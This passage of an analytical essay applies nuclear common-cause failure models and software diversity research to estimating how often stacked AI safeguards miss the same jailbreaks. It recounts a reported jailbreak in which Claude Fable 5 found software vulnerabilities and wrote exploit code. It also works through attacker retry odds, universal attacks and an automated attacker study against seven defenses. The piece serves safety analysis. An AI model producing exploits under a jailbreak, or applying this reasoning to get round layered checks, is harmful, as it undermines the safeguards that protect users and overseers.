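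The correction can be large when the instances have identical weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that three instances check every request, each misses 10% of harmful ones, and the company blocks a request if any instance flags it. The product rule again gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%. But if 8% of harmful requests exploit a blind spot in the weights and get past every instance, and the remaining misses come from chance, the three together still miss about 8%. A hundred instances would also miss about 8%, because adding instances removes only the errors that come from chance.

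Designers of reactor controls have the same difficulty with software. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) analyzes a reactor shutdown system with redundant processors in each of four separate divisions. The redundancy protects against one processor burning out. Because the analysis assumes that the processors come from one manufacturer and run identical software, its fault tree also includes events in which they fail together, within one division or across all four. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) names common-cause failure as one of the new difficulties that digital controls bring to nuclear plants.

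An instance that reviews another's answer may do better than one that votes on the same prompt, since it has a different task and doesn't have to read the conversation that jailbroke the first instance. But it could judge the answer harmless for the same reason the first instance wrote it. A reviewer from another developer would have different weights, but Yang's results suggest it might still share some blind spots.

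### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Copies also help keep a service running. If one server crashes, a copy on another can take the next request. This redundancy protects customers against broken hardware, but not against a decision that applies to the model itself, such as one the US government made in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. That day it also gave a small group of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

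A reported jailbreak preceded the order, but accounts differ on how much it motivated the decision. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code to exploit one. In his letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump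 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later found that every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, so this evidence is not neutral, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic also reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. The episode is therefore mainly evidence of how far a response to a defect reaches, and it can't show how much damage a universal jailbreak would do.

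The withdrawal affected every copy. People who had never heard of the technique lost access, as did the partners using Mythos 5, although the government let some American organizations resume using it on June 26. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no narrower way to comply, so the withdrawal was broader than the defect required.

The repair also reached every copy. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access returned the next day. The owners of a hundred plants with the same faulty valve would have to replace it a hundred times, but a software company can change every copy with one update. Cooper and Kuritzky mention a similar benefit at their two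 reactors, which share training and procedures. Sharing them could raise or lower the risk, but analysts generally expect it to help.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This affects every user of the model, as would any mistake in the classifier. A 99% block rate applies to each attempt, so if misses were random, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the company noticed the attempts first. Anthropic says that what gets through in those cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

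Customers who depended on Fable 5 alone had no backup during the 19 days it was offline, however many copies the company had been running. Customers who could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, did so. Anthropic now sends requests blocked by the new classifier to Opus 4.8, which provides some diversity. But an order covering all of the company's models would have removed that backup too.

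## The beta factor and related models

When several pumps, classifiers or copies of a model back each other up, an analyst needs to estimate how often one cause will defeat all of them. In 1975 the reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed doing this with the ordinary failure probabilities and one extra parameter, the beta factor (β). Later models use more parameters and handle larger groups better. One of them, which treats shared causes as shocks, also fits a universal jailbreak more closely.

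### The beta-factor calculation

Suppose that each part fails with probability Q when the system needs it. Fleming's model splits Q in two. A part fails with probability βQ from a cause that also fails every one of its partners, and with probability (1 − β)Q for a reason of its own. Three parts can therefore all fail in two ways: either the shared cause occurs, or each part fails for its own reason. Adding the two gives

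P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³.

(The sum is very slightly too high, because it counts twice the cases in which both happen.)

In a hypothetical system, three safeguard layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that also defeats the other two. This shared cause lets 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests past all three layers. Each layer also misses 9% of harmful requests independently, and three such misses coincide with probability 0.09³, or about 0.07%. In total, the layers let through about 1.07% of harmful requests, more than ten times the 0.1% that the product rule gives.

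Adding layers shrinks only the second term, and that term is already small.

| Layers, each missing 10% | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

Adding a fourth layer reduces the beta-factor result by about 6%, and adding a fifth layer reduces it by less than 1%, although both reductions would be much larger under the product rule. Halving β to 0.05 with only three layers reduces the result by 45%, even though each layer's own failure probability stays the same.

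If β stays at 0.1, halving every layer's miss rate, Q, works just as well, and the formula gives 0.51%. But β is the share of a layer's misses that all the layers have in common, so it can change when Q does. A company that removes only the misses peculiar to each layer lowers Q to 0.05 but raises β to 0.2, and its three layers still let through about 1%. Yang's extra cloud-computing rules had much the same effect.

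Smaller values of β also start to matter as the layers improve. With three layers, the shared term is as large as the product-rule estimate once β reaches about Q², which is 1% for layers that miss 10% of harmful requests and 1 in 10,000 for layers that miss 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that β is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 misses by one layer, none of them shared. A layer that misses 1% of harmful requests would have to be tested on about three million of them to produce that many misses. A company with three very good layers therefore has little hope of showing that the product rule applies to them.

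β is also roughly the probability that the shared cause is at work once an analyst knows that one part has failed. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe three ways of handling that situation in the risk software they develop. Applied to the three layers above, after an attack has gotten past refusal training, they give very different answers:

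- If the analyst knows that the cause affects refusal training alone, the other two layers keep their usual figures, and both miss with probability 1.8%.
- If the analyst assumes that the shared cause has occurred, both miss for certain.
- If the analyst doesn't know the cause, the probability of the shared cause rises from βQ to β, and both miss with probability of about 11%.

The third treatment can raise a plant's calculated risk enough that operators may have to shut it down. The software therefore lets users record that they have tested the related parts successfully, which lowers the estimate. A safeguards team can do the equivalent much faster by trying the same attack on each of the other layers. A layer that blocks that one prompt could still share the underlying weakness, so the test is more convincing if it includes variations of the attack.

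### Models for larger groups

The beta-factor model cannot represent a cause that fails exactly two parts out of three. The multiple Greek letter model can, because it adds a parameter for each additional part. In this model, β is the probability that the cause of one part's failure has also failed at least one other part. γ (gamma) is the probability that a cause that has failed at least one other part has failed at least two, δ (delta) is the probability that a cause that has failed at least two others has failed at least three, and so on. With three parts and γ equal to 1, the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

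The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of failed parts. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines αₖ as the number of failure events that disabled exactly k parts of a group, divided by the total number of failure events. In an invented example, plants record 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump fails in 90 of the events, two fail in 6 and all three fail in 4, so α₁ is 0.90, α₂ is 0.06 and α₃ is 0.04.

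In the same record, the 100 events involve 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 failed pumps. Of these, 24 failed along with another, so β is 24/114, or 0.21. Twelve of the 24 belong to triple failures, so γ is 0.5. Shared causes account for 10% of the events but 21% of the failed pumps, so an analyst who mistook one figure for the other would be wrong by a factor of about two.

To use alpha factors in a fault tree, an analyst converts them into the probability that one shared cause fails a particular set of k parts. Bäckström and colleagues give the formula for a group of m parts as

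Qₖ = [k ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ ÷ αₜ) × Q,

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 partners that fail with a given part, and αₜ is α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ. (This version suits parts that a plant tests all at once, which is also what happens when testers put one harmful request to every layer. Analysts use a different formula for parts that a plant tests in turn.) With Q at 10%, the pump figures give 1.05% for the triple failure. Adding the ways in which a pair and a single failure, or three single failures, could coincide brings the total to about 1.2%. The beta-factor model with β at 0.21 gives 2.2%, because it assumes that every shared cause disables all three pumps.

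When any one of three safeguards can block a request, a double failure still leads to a blocked answer, but a triple failure lets a harmful one through. A company that records only how often two of its layers miss the same request has measured β but not γ.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) recommends the alpha factor model over the multiple Greek letter model because it has a firm statistical sampling basis and analysts can derive defensible uncertainty ranges for it. Plant data consist of events, so two pumps that fail from one cause are a single observation, and a method that counts them as two overstates the evidence. Testers who run one jailbreak on 500 harmful questions and report 500 results overstate their evidence in the same way.

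### Shocks that hit every part

Both of those models describe how many parts fail together, but not the cause. An appendix to the 1998 guidelines by Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall describes the binomial failure rate model, in which parts can fail independently, from nonlethal shocks, or from lethal shocks. A nonlethal shock fails each part separately with probability p, while a lethal shock fails every part in the group. If nonlethal shocks arrive at rate μ and lethal ones at rate ω, shocks alone disable all m parts at rate μpᵐ + ω.

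A harmful request to an AI system can carry something like either kind of shock. In the invented example below, each of three layers misses 10% of all harmful requests, as before, but those misses now have three sources. (This simplifies the model, in which independent failures can also occur during a shock.)

| Kind of harmful request | Share of requests | Each layer's miss rate | All three layers miss |
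|---|---|---|---|
| No special technique (independent failures) | 90% | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Technique that works on some attempts (nonlethal shock) | 9% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Universal attack that always works (lethal shock) | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The three layers let through 2.1% of the requests. The universal attack accounts for 1 percentage point of that, the partly effective technique for 1.1 points, and requests without any technique for about 0.01 points. A fourth layer like the others halves the contribution of the partly effective technique and reduces the total to 1.6%. As the company adds more such layers, the total approaches 1%, because none of them stops the universal attack.

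Fleming's model can reproduce these results only if β changes with the number of layers, from 0.21 for three layers to 0.16 for four. A company that used the β estimated from three layers would underestimate the benefit of adding a fourth, because the model treats every shared miss as if it came from a lethal shock.

Most attacks that evaluators count as universal aren't strictly lethal, because the thresholds for universality allow some failures. An attack that gets answers to six of eight queries succeeds 75% of the time. If three layers respond to it independently, each misses it about 91% of the time, which makes it a severe nonlethal shock. An attack that gets past all three layers on all eight queries looks lethal, but a fourth layer that works differently might still stop it. Whether an attack is lethal therefore depends on which layers are in place.

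Retrying further blurs the distinction between lethal and nonlethal shocks. In 20 independent attempts, the partly effective technique in the table has a 93% chance of getting past all three layers at least once. It is therefore a nonlethal shock when risk is modeled per request, but close to a lethal one when risk is modeled per determined attacker. Attempts aren't always independent, however. A classifier generally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a prompt that a classifier has blocked.

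### How analysts estimate the parameters

Nuclear analysts get their parameters from records of real failures. According to NRC guidance, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the event reports that plants file and two databases of equipment failures for events that might have a shared cause, then code each one into a database. In the 1998 edition, which covered events from 1980 through 1995, two data analysts reviewed every event, and a risk analyst and an expert from outside the laboratory then checked the results. Marshall and colleagues still listed the analysts' interpretation as a source of uncertainty, because the written descriptions often left out information.

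Analysts often find it hardest to judge whether a second part failed. For example, one pump might seize while an identical pump keeps running but makes a grinding noise. The analyst records an impact vector, a list of probabilities that the event amounted to no failures, one failure, two failures and so on. If the analyst thinks the second pump had a 30% chance of failing when needed, the vector is (0, 0.7, 0.3). The event then adds 0.7 to the count of single failures and 0.3 to the count of double failures, so the counts used to estimate an alpha factor needn't be whole numbers.

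Plants also differ in how many redundant components they have, so an event that disabled both pumps at one plant doesn't directly show what it would have done at a plant with four. Mosleh and colleagues have the analyst decide whether the cause was a lethal shock, which would have disabled all four, or a nonlethal one, which each additional pump might have survived. An AI company that adds a layer of defense can test the layer by replaying known jailbreaks, but it still has to guess how the layer would perform against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

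Most kinds of equipment have had too few shared failures for analysts to estimate beta from their records alone. Analysts therefore begin with a prior, a range of plausible values based on the pooled records of many kinds of equipment, and adjust it using the records of the kind they are studying. In an invented example, the prior carries as much weight as 100 past events, 2 of them shared, and one kind of valve has had 10 failure events, 1 of them shared. The valve's record alone gives 10%, but the combined estimate is 3/110, or 2.7%. With so few events, the result depends mostly on which records the analyst chose to pool.

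Some events in the pool couldn't happen at the plant under study, so Mosleh and colleagues give each event an applicability factor between 0 and 1. In their example, an event in which clams fouled equipment gets a zero for a plant with no clams in its water. Marshall and colleagues likewise recommend checking that the recorded events are relevant before using the published estimates.

Analysts put all this effort into a few parameters because the results depend so heavily on them. Mosleh and colleagues analyzed an auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies a plant's steam generators with water when the main supply fails, and found that over 93% of its unavailability came from combinations of failures that included a common-cause event. Leaving out those combinations would understate the system's unavailability by a factor of at least 14. They put the error from ignoring common-cause failures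 at two orders of magnitude.

### The 2026 update of the nuclear parameters

Idaho National Laboratory updates the American parameters for the NRC every five years. According to Ma and colleagues, the current set uses events from 2006 through 2020. The next set, planned for 2026, will use events from 2011 through 2025 and will replace the single generic prior with separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else.

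That change matters because typical prior values for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the generic ones, while those for strainers are two to three times the generic values. For years, analysts who relied on the generic prior had been combining equipment whose units seldom fail together and equipment whose units often do. The differences are smaller in the final estimates, which also reflect each component's own failure record.

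A harder problem is that shared failures at the plants have become rarer, which leaves less data for estimates. The plants averaged 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Events that disabled an entire group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become increasingly difficult and that analysts may need a new method.

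Splitting the data more finely makes the shortage worse. When Wishart and colleagues examined parameters estimated separately for each kind of cause, they found that about a quarter had error factors above 20. An error factor of 20 means that the true value could plausibly be 20 times higher or lower than the middle estimate, so a middle estimate of 2% has a plausible range of 0.1% to 40%. Wishart and colleagues would treat such a parameter as undetermined and use other methods, such as asking experts. The NRC is concerned that uncertainty about the modeling could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate how often parts fail together.

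Work on common-cause parameters for digital controls, the part of a nuclear plant most like an AI safeguard, is at an earlier stage. Ma and colleagues report that in fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked the laboratory to explore whether operating records could support such parameters. They would use these parameters only for redundant channels that fail from the same fault. If one faulty controller disables several pumps, they say, the analyst should model that dependency explicitly.

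### What the parameters assume

Standard common-cause models treat the parts in a group as interchangeable. Bäckström and colleagues point out that the parts must share one mathematical model and one set of data, which is reasonable for three identical pumps. Layers of AI safeguards, however, may have very different miss rates. Suppose that three layers miss 20%, 5% and 1% of harmful requests (these figures are also invented), and that the other two miss everything the strongest one misses. Then β is 1 for the strongest layer, which shares all of its misses, and 0.05 for the weakest, which shares only 5% of its own.

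Bäckström and colleagues avoid the problem with the basic parametric model, which assigns a probability directly to each combination of failures. This requires more parameters: three dissimilar layers need seven probabilities, compared with three for identical layers, and ten dissimilar layers need 1,023. Plant operators could never observe enough failures to estimate so many. AI testers, however, can run thousands of attacks against every layer and record which layers miss each one. With only a few layers, this makes β unnecessary, at least for describing how the layers perform on those attacks.

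The nuclear parameters also depend on a pool of comparable events. Plants report their failures to one regulator, whose analysts code them by one set of rules. AI developers mostly publish results for their own systems, with different thresholds for what counts as a universal jailbreak, and outsiders often can't tell which layers an attack got past. Even with a common pool, applicability factors would be hard to assign. An analyst can give clam-related failures a factor of zero at a plant with no clams in its water, since it will almost certainly have none next year. A patched jailbreak deserves a zero only for its exact wording, because attackers may rebuild it in another form.

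A company without its own pool of data could borrow a number from the nuclear industry. The prior for an average pair of parts has an α₂ of 0.0205, which converts to a β of about 4%. For failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris surging into a water intake, Wishart and colleagues report an α₂ of 0.219, which converts to a β of about 36%. If three layers each miss 10%, the combined miss rate is 0.5% with the first β and 3.6% with the second. The argument for the larger β is that a universal attack, like the debris, is an outside force that hits everything at once. But Wishart and colleagues don't think analysts should use a common-cause parameter for debris, because those failures aren't random. They follow directly from the event that stressed the plant, and a risk model should represent them as consequences of it.

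The last assumption is that failure rates stay roughly constant. In the nuclear industry, shared failures became ten times rarer in about 20 years, but that change was slow enough for a 15-year window to give a usable average. A 15-year window for AI safeguards would reach back to 2011, before any of the current ones existed, and Fable 5's safeguards changed within three weeks.

The rates also depend on people outside the company. In the table of shocks, 1% of harmful requests carried the universal attack. If someone posted that attack online and its share rose to 10%, while the share of requests using no technique fell by the same amount, the same three layers would let through about 11% of harmful requests instead of 2.1%. The β that matches their joint failures would rise from 0.21 to about 0.6.

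## Why safeguards of different design fail together

Common-cause parameters measure how often parts fail together, but they don't explain why parts built in different ways by different people would fail together. Software engineers met this problem early. Programs don't wear out, so they fail only on inputs that their programmers handled wrongly, and identical programs, like copies of a model, share every such mistake. The usual remedy is to add a second program with different code.

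### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other. The programs run in parallel, and the system takes the majority answer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) compares the idea to the belief that two heads are better than one. Airbus uses software diversity in several of its aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Cost was another obstacle, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply. However, programs from a single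 model would presumably share its tendencies.

The arithmetic behind the method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a "gold" program that had been through several million tests.

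The programs were very reliable, averaging about 700 failures in the million tests, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

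The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs, but no Virginia program failed on any of those.

Some of the overlap came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for either mistake. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

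Critics objected that the programs were written by students, not professional developers. Knight and Leveson replied that many of the students had already worked as programmers, and that the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they also complained that some advocates of N-version programming had described their work inaccurately.

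*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) suggests that the structure of the launch problem may have caused many of the joint failures. The problem combines many conditions with OR logic, so an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Errors in different programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, even when the errors are unrelated. Bishop says this effect could make joint failures ten or even a hundred times as common as independence predicts, so it might explain much of the tenfold excess. It can't explain all of it, because the programmers did make identical mistakes. A later NASA experiment used a problem with little scope for this effect, and its programs still failed together often enough that an average group of three failed a quarter as often as a single program.

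### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a general reason to expect this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine all the programmers who might write a program and define θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. If some inputs are more difficult than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

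They illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. Someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of cases. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails is evidence that the conditions favor tails.

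The same reasoning gives a general result for two programs chosen at random from the population:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The product rule is correct only if every input is equally difficult, so that the variance is zero. A low average failure rate doesn't make the rule any safer. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs that fail, on average, on two in 10,000 inputs. About 99% of the inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes up to a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five such programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence model predicts an improvement of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

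*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes how the engineer R. P. Hughes reached a similar model for hardware. If one of two pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, whoever writes aircraft software is more likely to make mistakes in how it handles a landing in severe wind shear than in how it handles level flight on a calm day.

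These results are averages over all the pairs that the population could produce. As the Virginia and Irvine programs showed, a particular pair can be much better or much worse than the average, and a company that builds one set of safeguards has only a single sample from that population.

### The covariance equation

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop with different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard to handle with one method may be easy with another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried this version over to intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for attacks. Their equation applies equally to two layers of AI safeguards:

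P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

- x is one possible attack, described in full detail, and Σ means a sum over all possible attacks.
- P(x) is the probability that the next attack will be x. Together, these probabilities make up the attack profile.
- θ_A(x) is the probability that layer A misses attack x, and θ_B(x) is the same for layer B.
- Q_A and Q_B are the two layers' overall miss rates, which are the averages of θ_A and θ_B weighted by P(x).
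- cov(θ_A, θ_B) is the covariance, the average of (θ_A(x) − Q_A) × (θ_B(x) − Q_B), again weighted by P(x). It is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss.

The equation assumes that for any one attack, the two layers' misses are independent. Littlewood and Strigini make this assumption more plausible by counting shared conditions, such as heavy network traffic, as part of the attack's description. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, it either always misses a given attack or never does, so the assumption holds automatically.

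The miss rates and the mix of attacks in the following example are invented. Nine attacks in ten are routine and one in ten is novel. Within each kind, every attack is equally hard to catch, and the two layers miss independently.

| | Routine attacks (90%) | Novel attacks (10%) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A misses | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Layer B misses | 5% | 70% | 11.5% |
| Both miss | 0.25% | 56% | 5.8% |

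The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.125 × 0.115 = 0.014 from the overall miss rates. The true joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.058, about four times as high. The difference, 0.044, is the covariance.

Novel attacks are only 10% of the total, but they make up 64% of the attacks that layer A misses. The attacks that reach layer B are therefore much harder than the full set, and B misses 47% of them, compared with 11.5% of all attacks. The result would be the same even if the two layers came from different companies and had no code, training data or base model in common. An analyst who searched them for a shared component, as one would with two pumps, might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the product rule was safe to use.

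Nobody can know θ_A and θ_B for every possible attack. Littlewood and Strigini suggest sorting attacks into types and estimating each layer's miss rate for each type, as in the table. The calculation is then exact if, within every type, at least one layer is equally likely to miss every attack. Otherwise, it leaves out any covariance within types. Suppose both layers always miss the same half of the novel attacks, and A and B independently miss 60% and 40% of the rest. Their average miss rates on novel attacks are still 80% and 70%, but both now miss 62% of these attacks instead of 56%, and the overall joint miss rate rises from 5.8% to 6.4%.

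A company can avoid estimating the covariance by testing the two layers together, which measures the left side of the equation directly but takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 trials without a failure. Testers of AI systems can run that many attacks, but the result applies only if the attacks come in the same mix as real ones, and attackers can change the mix. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the much lower failure rates that aircraft require.

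### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making redundant parts less alike. The simplest, separation, means shielding the parts from common causes of failure, as when software managers keep teams apart. Separation can be expected to achieve independence at best, and it normally falls short because the parts still receive the same inputs. Layers A and B in the example could be completely separate and still both miss the same 5.8% of attacks.

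Separate teams also work from the same requirements. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. When testers compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults appeared in only one program because the teams interpreted the requirements differently, but two appeared in two programs. For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent is a company's policy on which requests count as harmful. If the policy leaves out a kind of harm, every safeguard based on it could have the same gap.

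Forced diversity means requiring the builders to work differently, for example with different algorithms. If the two methods make different inputs difficult, the covariance falls. It can even become negative, and then the parts fail together less often than independence predicts. In Littlewood's analysis, the worst case is that exactly the same inputs are difficult for both methods. Even then, the result is no worse than if everyone had used one method, provided the parts are equally reliable.

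Researchers have also measured negative correlation between failures. In a follow-up to the reactor project, they switched individual faults on and off to see which ones caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one fault produced a wrong answer only when the correct output was 0 and the other only when it was 1. Safeguards can't benefit in this way because they all miss in the same direction, by passing harmful text as harmless. Their failures could be negatively correlated only if they were strong against different kinds of attack.

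In tailored diversity, the designer learns where each part is weak and pairs it with one that is strong there, much as an engineer might pair a component that is most reliable in the cold with one that is most reliable in the heat. In the invented example, a company could replace layer B with layer C, which misses 20% of routine attacks but only 10% of novel ones.

| Pair of layers | Second layer's own miss rate | Product rule | Both actually miss |
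|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| A and C | 19% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Layer C is considerably worse than B by itself, but A and C work better together than A and B. The covariance between A and C is negative, so together they miss fewer attacks than the product rule predicts. A company that kept the two layers with the lowest overall miss rates would choose A and B, and would let through more than three times as many attacks as A and C would.

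Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that doesn't require independence within each type of attack. For each type, the share of attacks that both layers miss can't exceed the share missed by the layer that is better against that type. For A and C, the limit is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. Even if their misses overlapped as much as possible, A and C would together miss slightly fewer attacks than A and B do when their misses are independent within each type.

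To make this comparison, a company needs each layer's miss rate for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2004 that evaluations of intrusion detectors often gave only an average. The choice also depends on how common each type of attack is. If novel attacks made up less than about 1.5% of the total, B would be the better partner for A, because it catches more of the routine attacks that A misses.

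A designer can tailor a layer only to weaknesses that someone has already found. Account-level monitoring has a better chance of catching a novel attack because it doesn't have to recognize the attack's text.

### The value of a dependent layer

Even a dependent layer reduces the number of attacks that get through, unless it misses everything the first one misses. In the original example, adding B to A cuts the miss rate from 12.5% to 5.8%. If the two layers failed independently, the rate would fall to 1.4%, so B helps much less than it appears to, but it still stops more than half of the attacks that get past A.

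The benefit of pairing can be very different for the two programs. In a system that fails only when both programs do, pairing the two that failed together 323 times would reduce the Irvine program's failures from 936 to 323. It would not reduce the Virginia program's failures, because the Irvine program failed on every input that the Virginia program failed on.

The benefit can also depend on which programs happen to be combined. In the NASA experiment that Bishop describes, majority voting hid every failure in 60% to 80% of the possible groups of three programs, depending on the operating mode. In about 10% of the groups, it reduced failures by a fifth or less.

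Majority voting has a further weakness that layered safeguards usually avoid. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of the population fails on certain inputs, adding more voters makes a wrong result on those inputs more likely. When any one layer can block a request, an extra layer that leaves the others unchanged can only reduce the number of attacks that get through. But it can also block more harmless requests. If A and B each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests (another invented figure), together they block between 1% and 2%. Layers that differ enough to catch each other's misses will probably also wrongly block different harmless requests, which pushes the total toward 2%.

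Whether the extra layer is worth having depends on what it would take to do without it. To match the pair with layer A alone, the company would have to reduce layer A's miss rate on novel attacks from 80% to about 13%, assuming its performance on routine attacks stayed the same.

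## Measured correlation among AI safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed report that nobody had measured the covariance between the misses of any two safeguards that developers routinely stack around language models. Their study appeared in August 2026 and was revised that November, and Yang's appeared in October. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attacker to search for ways past each safeguard, while Yang tested safeguards on a fixed list of dangerous actions that nobody had adapted to them.

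Both studies report a correlation called φ (phi), which is the covariance rescaled so that it doesn't depend so heavily on how often each layer misses:

φ = [P(both miss) − Q_A · Q_B] ÷ √[Q_A(1 − Q_A) · Q_B(1 − Q_B)].

Q_A and Q_B are the two layers' miss rates. φ is 0 when the product rule holds and 1 when the layers miss exactly the same requests. If one layer misses more often than the other, φ stays below 1 even if the worse layer misses every request the better one misses.

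### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Two are filters that look for statistically unusual text, and two are probes of the model's activations. The others are a separate classifier known as a guard model, a safety instruction placed before the user's prompt, and a defense that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They ran the experiment three times with different random choices.

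They distinguish three things a tester might mean by saying that layers are weak together. The first is behavior-level co-vulnerability, where separate prompts get the same harmful answer past each layer. The second is prompt-level co-failure, where one prompt gets past both layers. The third is the breach rate of the assembled stack, which is how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers running together.

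For a safeguard, a demand is one prompt, so a common-cause parameter describes prompt-level co-failure. The assembled breach rate corresponds to the top event of the fault tree, which the parameter is meant to help predict. Behavior-level co-vulnerability has no exact counterpart in the nuclear method. It lists the harmful answers that an attacker could obtain if each layer stood alone. It is the easiest of the three to measure because a tester can attack the layers one at a time.

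### The same attack run twice

The attack succeeded 74% of the time against unprotected Vicuna. Adding any one of the seven safeguards left the success rate between 65% and 75%, except for the guard model, which reduced it to 3%.

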